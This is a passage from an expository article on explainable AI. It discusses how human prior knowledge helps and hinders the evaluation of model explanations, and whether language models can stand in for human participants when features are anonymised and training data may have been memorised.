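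Valerie Chen and colleagues call this intuition about the outcome. They also found that people used intuition about features to judge the explanations themselves. One participant, P31, noticed that the model had picked up "university" in the biography of an "adjunct clinical lecturer" but had missed "adjunct", and doubted that the person was a professor. Other participants worked out someone's career stage from age, education and profession, then complained that the explanation gave age too little weight. Knowledge could also make a prediction more convincing. When the model predicted "professor" and highlighted medical words, P31 realised that the person could be a professor of medicine and accepted the prediction.

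A third kind of intuition concerned the limits of AI. Some participants distrusted predictions that gave a lot of weight to gender, and many became suspicious when the model had been wrong about both similar examples.

### When people were right to overrule the model

The researchers chose the cases so that the model was right 62.5 percent of the time. Participants' accuracy was as follows:

| | Alone | With feature attributions | With similar examples |
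|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Biographies | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

With examples, people did better than either they or the model did alone. The improvement over working alone was statistically significant for biographies (*p* = 0.04) but not for income (*p* = 0.07). Valerie Chen and colleagues treat these tests as exploratory because the sample was small.

They also report how often people ended up with the right answer, depending on whether the model and the person's own earlier answer had been right. Adding the two tasks together gives these counts:

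| Model's prediction | Person's earlier answer | Final answer right, attributions | Final answer right, examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | 13 of 31 | 24 of 38 |
| wrong | wrong | 3 of 47 | 10 of 40 |
| right | right | 89 of 95 | 88 of 88 |
| right | wrong | 25 of 35 | 26 of 42 |

With attributions, people corrected 16 wrong predictions but also changed 16 right ones to wrong answers, so overall accuracy did not improve. With examples, they corrected 34 wrong predictions and again changed 16 right ones to wrong answers.

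In six of the 16 harmful interventions with attributions, the participant had already answered correctly alone and the model agreed, but the participant then switched to a wrong answer. These participants switched mainly because they disagreed with something in the explanation, such as the exact weight of a feature.

Domain knowledge explains less of the examples' success than it seems to. In 23 cases the model had been wrong about both similar examples, and in all 23 it was also wrong about the case itself. Participants answered 20 of these correctly. They corrected only 14 of the other 55 wrong predictions, or 25 percent, close to the 21 percent they corrected with attributions. Someone who saw the features named only "feature A" and "feature B" could also notice that the model had been wrong twice and choose the other income bracket. The theorem that people need intuition to detect a model's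 errors doesn't rule this out, because it applies to explanations produced from the model alone, whereas these examples included true answers.

The gain also depended on how often the model was wrong. If *r* is the share of wrong predictions that people correct, *w* is the share of right predictions that they spoil, and *a* is the model's accuracy, people's advantage over the model is

*r*(1 − *a*) − *wa*.

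With examples, *r* was 38.5 percent and *w* was 9.2 percent for income, and they were 48.7 and 15.4 percent for biographies. On ordinary test data, the income model was right 80.8 percent of the time and the biography model 75.4 percent. At those accuracies, the advantage of almost 9 points shrinks to about zero in both tasks. With attributions, people would do about 8 points worse than the income model and 2 points worse than the biography model. People might interfere less with a model they had seen make fewer mistakes.

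### Why "problems" predicts a good review

An explanation can also conflict with what people know because the model has found a real pattern they haven't thought of. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, studied classifiers trained to tell one-star from five-star Amazon reviews. The word "problems" predicted a good review because satisfied customers write "no more problems" or "without any problems". The classifiers looked at words one at a time and ignored very common ones, probably including "no", so "problems" had to stand for the whole phrase. "Fit" predicted a bad review of a car product because customers expect a part to fit and tend to mention it only when it doesn't.

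A word's meaning doesn't determine what it predicts. In a collection with equally many good and bad reviews, the share of reviews containing word *w* that are good is

*P*(good | *w*) = *P*(*w* | good) / [*P*(*w* | good) + *P*(*w* | bad)].

If, say, 3 percent of good reviews and 2 percent of bad ones contained "problems", 60 percent of the reviews with that word would be good. The surprising words in the study were unlikely to be flukes, because the researchers trained each classifier on 200,000 reviews and used only words whose removal made its predictions significantly worse.

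They asked 300 people about four such words each. Participants judged whether a word pointed to a good or a bad review, described situations in which a reviewer might use it that way, and said whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. The correct answer to the last question was always yes. One group of 50 saw only the word. The other groups also saw one or two of the following:

- a pie chart of how many reviews with the word were good and how many were bad
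- 25 good and 25 bad reviews containing the word
- common phrases containing the word, such as "no more problems" and "problems since", sorted by whether they came from good or bad reviews

People who saw only the word chose the right direction 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing. In half of the cases where they chose correctly, they then said the AI should not treat the word as strong evidence, so they got both answers right 25 percent of the time.

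The pie chart significantly improved both results. The improvement in judging the direction is unsurprising, since the chart almost shows the answer. But the chart didn't help people describe valid situations, and people who saw it found the system no more understandable or trustworthy than people who didn't. The phrases helped people judge the direction and describe situations. The full reviews, when shown alone, helped people describe situations and made them more likely to get both answers right. They did not significantly improve judgements of the direction, perhaps because people saw equal numbers of good and bad reviews. Combining the pie chart with phrases or reviews improved both judgements, and people rated the system as more helpful and trustworthy. Qu and colleagues warn that numbers alone may persuade people to accept a feature without understanding why it works.

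People drew on what they knew about shoppers to make sense of the words. One wrote that "people don't tend to be happy if something just works." Renaming the word would have prevented wrong first guesses, but it would also have prevented this kind of reasoning.

### Confound or part of the task

Whether researchers should remove prior knowledge depends on what they want to find out. It is a confound if they want to know whether an explanation conveys what the model does. In a study by Valerie Chen and colleagues, the answers participants gave when working alone matched the income model's predictions on 68 percent of the profiles. The participants could therefore have scored 68 percent on a forward simulation test with the same profiles just by giving their own opinions.

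When a study tests whether people can catch the model's errors, their prior knowledge is part of what is being tested. Renaming the features in such a study would put participants in a situation that no real user faces.

Qu and colleagues mention a model that had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death for pneumonia patients. Like the link between "problems" and good reviews, this was a real pattern in the data, because doctors had treated patients with asthma more intensively and more of them survived. A hospital that gave these patients less care because the model predicted a low risk would endanger them. Someone with medical knowledge can see why this feature needs attention, but not if it is called "feature C".

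Keeping the real names doesn't guarantee that people use the explanation to find errors. P11 needed only the record and the prediction to overrule the model. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly argues that people who know how to solve a problem can check a language model's answer without an explanation. A study of error detection therefore needs a group that sees the same features and predictions without explanations. Valerie Chen and colleagues had no such group. On cases the model got wrong, their participants did worse with attributions than they had done alone, but seeing the wrong prediction may have been enough to cause that.

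### Rejecting correct explanations

The prior knowledge that helps people notice errors also leads them to reject explanations that are surprising but correct, which weakens the case for keeping it. This happens to professionals too. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment at a public employment service in the European Union, where counsellors assessed whether newly unemployed people were at high risk of staying out of work for a year or more. In three job centres, 79 counsellors saw a model's risk rating and six features that contributed to it. In three others, 77 counsellors saw only the rating.

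Counsellors made worse decisions when the explanation included a feature whose effect contradicted what they believed. Wan and colleagues think the contradiction drew the counsellors' attention to that feature and away from others that mattered. The researchers randomised only six job centres, so differences between the centres may have affected the comparison. However, the counsellors were making real decisions in their own field. Renaming the features would have removed the contradiction, but it would also have prevented the counsellors from using what they knew about unemployment.

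People may not realise that their own beliefs affect how they judge explanations. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, showed eight people explanations of why certain words predict fake hotel reviews, for example that fake reviews often use prominent place or brand names. Seven of the eight accepted explanations that matched their own rules of thumb and rejected others. The researchers call this calibrated trust, but trust is calibrated only if the explanations people accept are right more often than those they reject. Untrained people are bad at spotting fake reviews, so their rules of thumb are a poor test. The explanations can still be useful. In an earlier experiment with 220 people, those who read such explanations became better at detecting fake reviews than those who saw only the predictive words.

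Beliefs can also stop people from looking for errors. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants often paid little attention to the details of an explanation, especially if the AI's suggestion matched what they already thought. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that agreement with a model's answer affected people's trust more than anything else, even when the model's reasoning was flawed. Prior knowledge is therefore least useful when the person and the model make the same mistake. When Valerie Chen and colleagues showed participants attributions, the participants corrected only 3 of the 47 wrong predictions on which their own earlier answer had also been wrong.

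A study that includes only a model's errors can't measure how often this scepticism misleads people. Someone who rejects every surprising explanation will correctly reject the one about asthma, but will also wrongly reject the one about "problems". To measure both effects, researchers need to include surprising explanations of correct predictions and report how often people reject them, as well as how often people catch mistakes.

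## Language models as stand-in participants, with anonymised features

Testing people on enough surprising and ordinary cases is slow and expensive, so some researchers now give the questions to language models instead. But language models also have prior knowledge, because their training text covers incomes, diseases and drink-driving, and may even include the dataset the test questions come from.

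### What anonymising takes away from a language model

In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to predict incomes from the census data used in many explanation studies. GPT-4 could reproduce the first rows of the data file word for word, but not rows from the middle. Given 20 solved examples, it predicted 81 percent of incomes correctly. Its accuracy fell to 63 percent when the researchers replaced the feature names with X1, X2 and so on, turned categories into codes and rescaled the numbers.

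Memory of the file explains little of this drop. When the researchers changed the wording and rounded the numbers but kept the meaning, GPT-4 still got 79 percent right. On similar income data from 2022, which GPT-4 showed no sign of having memorised, anonymising lowered its accuracy from 78 to 57 percent. GPT-4 mostly lost the use of its general knowledge about who earns more, so it had to learn from the examples, which it was not very good at. On an artificial task with two nameless features, it did about as well as logistic regression, a standard statistical method, but it fell behind as the number of features grew.

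Language models can also resemble people in how they use familiar names. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024), Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues gave seven models the drink-driving and chemical-safety tasks from the Dublin experiments. The two best models reproduced six of the nine statistical conclusions about people. One of them, Qwen 2 72B, matched all the conclusions about predicting the app, including the advantage of the familiar domain. The models were worst at reproducing people's confidence. The researchers warn that the human study may have been in the training data. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) tested ten models on a wider range of human experiments and found limited and inconsistent agreement with people. Larger models and simple combinations of models did not reliably improve it.

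### A made-up domain with five features

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) compared 14 language models with the published results of five human studies. The tasks ranged from improving a diabetes classifier to choosing a film. The researchers expected the models to rank the types of explanation in the same order as people did, but not to match people's scores.

For their teaching experiment, they started from the drink-driving study by Warren and colleagues, in which people did best with counterfactual explanations, then causal ones, then none. The app in that study used a published blood-alcohol formula that the models had probably encountered in training. Kenny and colleagues therefore invented a domain with five features called *x*₁ to *x*₅. The first two are 0 or 1 and the others are positive numbers. The outcome is 1 when the following score is at least 4.71, and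 0 otherwise:

*S* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + 1.2 ln *x*₃ + ln *x*₄ + 1.5*x*₅ + 0.1*x*₁ ln *x*₃ + 0.1*x*₂ ln *x*₄.

The features also affect one another. A higher *x*₁ tends to raise *x*₃, a higher *x*₂ tends to raise *x*₄, and both *x*₃ and *x*₄ tend to raise *x*₅. The models never saw the formula or these relationships. They received five solved cases and predicted the outcomes of 300 new ones, under each of three conditions:

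| Condition | What the model received |
|---|---|
| Control | Five cases with their outcomes |
| Causal | The same cases, each with a sentence naming one feature value as part of the reason for the outcome |
| Counterfactual | The same cases, each paired with an altered case that had the opposite outcome |

In one case, *x*₃ was 2.63 and the outcome was 0. The causal sentence gave the value of *x*₃ as part of the reason. The counterfactual raised *x*₃ to 3.17, which also raised *x*₅ from 0.80 to 0.82, and the outcome became 1. Kenny and colleagues write in their main text that the causal group also received importance scores, but according to their appendix the models got only the sentence.

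A model can still guess well without feature names because all five features push the outcome in the same direction. Answering 1 when the values are larger will usually be right. Under the formula, about 66 percent of cases have the outcome 1, and answering 1 whenever *x*₁ or *x*₂ is 1 would be correct about 90 percent of the time. People seemed to guess in a similar way in the income experiment with "feature A" and "feature B". Reversing the effect of two or three features would have made this strategy much less useful.

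The counterfactual condition also contained ten solved cases, while the others had five. Some of this advantage comes with any counterfactual, since each one reveals the outcome of another case. But a model could benefit from the extra cases without using the pairing. A control condition with ten unpaired cases would have shown whether the pairing mattered.

The extra cases also changed the mix of outcomes. Two of the original five cases had the outcome 1, compared with five of the ten in the counterfactual condition. This could make a model more likely to answer 1, which would raise its score because 1 is the right answer to two-thirds of the test questions. In a smaller, separate test, GPT-5 mini gave the answer 1 on 42 percent of questions in the control condition and on 50 percent with counterfactuals. A shift of that size would raise the score on the main test by about 2 points even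 if the model changed its answers at random.

### What the matching rankings show

Kenny and colleagues measured agreement with the human ranking using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. The correlation was positive for 13 of the 14 models, and eight of these matched the human order exactly. To see how much the result depended on the choice of questions, they redrew the 300 questions at random 10,000 times. For 11 models, the resulting 95 percent interval was entirely above zero.

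Three conditions can be ranked in only six orders, so a random ranking has a one in six chance of an exact match and a one in two chance of a positive correlation. Fourteen independent random rankings would produce about two exact matches on average, and eight or more less than once in a thousand tries. But the models are not independent, because they were trained on overlapping text and received the same five cases and questions. Seven of the eight exact matches came from models made by two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. If all 14 models behaved alike, their agreement would count as a single match, which has a one in six chance of occurring at random.

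Besides chance, the number of solved cases could also explain the agreement with the human order. If every model did best with counterfactuals because they come with more solved cases, and the order of the other two conditions were random, all 14 correlations would be positive and about seven models would match the human order exactly. That is close to the actual result of 13 positive correlations and eight exact matches. For GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.8, the exact order held up when the researchers redrew the questions, so the causal sentences probably did help these three. But the researchers kept the same five solved cases, and a different five might have led to a different order.

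The human ranking is also uncertain. Kenny and colleagues treat it as fixed, although only one of the three differences between the groups was statistically significant. A separate test supported the overall trend, though.

Most importantly, people and models did different tasks. The people predicted decisions about alcohol, with real feature names and 40 practice cases, while the models worked with nameless features and five cases. Any disagreement between their rankings could therefore come from the participants or the domain, and even if the rankings agree, we still don't know whether people would rank the explanations the same way in the anonymised domain. Giving people the same task as the models would make the comparison much easier to interpret.

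Kenny and colleagues explain when a model should rank two conditions correctly even if its scores differ from people's. Let *h*₁ and *h*₂ be people's average scores in the two conditions, and let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the amounts by which the model's averages differ from them. The model is certain to preserve the order if

|*e*₁ − *e*₂| < |*h*₁ − *h*₂|.

A model that scores 20 points higher than people in both conditions can therefore still get the order right. In the teaching study, neighbouring human scores were only 2.2 and 2.4 points apart, so a small difference between *e*₁ and *e*₂ could reverse the order. Across 26 comparisons from four of the studies, more models tended to reproduce the human order when the gap between human scores was larger (a rank correlation of 0.54).

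### When the model already knows the answer

Kenny and colleagues kept the real feature names when they adapted the study in which people judged incomes and professions with an AI's advice. For incomes, all 14 models correlated positively with the human ranking, and eight of the intervals lay entirely above zero. This ranking also had three conditions, and the one that came first, similar examples, again gave the models extra solved cases.

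The models, however, guessed people's occupations from biographies so well without help that explanations could hardly improve their scores. Kenny and colleagues therefore use the income task for their main analysis and report the biography task separately.

Hiding class names can make the effect of explanations detectable. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o mini to predict the outputs of text classifiers, some of which sorted biographies by profession. The explanations listed the concepts that mattered most to the classifier, each described by a few words or a label. They made no detectable difference with real class names, but clearly helped when the researchers replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0".

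The models may have achieved some of this gain by working out what the new labels meant. A model that reads that Class_0 goes with words about operations can guess that it means "surgeon", then classify the remaining biographies from prior knowledge. It would score better without having learned anything specific to the classifier. Poché and colleagues conclude that the language models did not really grasp the classifiers they were predicting.

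Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that models may have memorised public datasets, but argue that this should matter little for rankings. Memorisation would raise accuracy in every condition, so the differences between explanations would remain, provided there was enough room for improvement. This holds if memory adds the same number of points everywhere. But suppose a model remembers the answers to a share *k* of the questions, and gets a share *a*₁ or *a*₂ of the others right depending on the explanation. The difference between its two scores is then

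(1 − *k*)(*a*₁ − *a*₂).

If the model remembers 90 percent of the answers, the order of the conditions stays the same, but a 10-point advantage shrinks to 1 point, or about four of the 416 cases that each model judged in each condition. Memory may also affect the conditions unequally. In the income task, both types of explanation came with the AI's advice, while the control condition came without it. Wrong advice could make a model abandon an answer it had remembered, but only in the two conditions with explanations.

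The researchers have limited direct evidence on memorisation. They asked GPT-4o to recall the average ratings people gave to different explanations of film recommendations in a study from 2000, and its answers correlated only weakly (0.21) with the published ratings. This makes it less likely that GPT-4o simply repeated the human results when it rated the same explanations. But the researchers checked only one model, and the film study collected opinions, so it had no correct answers to memorise. They consider memorised data a real concern only for the teaching and AI-advice studies, and they tested neither for it. They also note that a result may have been in a model's training data even if the model can't reproduce it on request.

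Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) show in *When Large Language Models Know the Table* that a recall test can easily miss such knowledge. When they asked models to reproduce rows of the census data, none succeeded. They then removed some values from real rows and offered five possible completions. All six models in their final comparison chose the right one more often than chance. Silvestri and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had seen the data, but general knowledge could produce the same result. For example, a model could rule out some wrong answers using the general pattern that managers tend to have more education, even if it had never seen the rows.

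Silvestri and colleagues also repeated their questions with neutral feature names and coded categories. On Titanic passenger data, the models' accuracy fell substantially. Kenny and colleagues could run their income study with both the original and the anonymised features. If the explanations ranked in the same order in both versions, the models' knowledge of incomes and of the dataset would be unlikely to explain the ranking.
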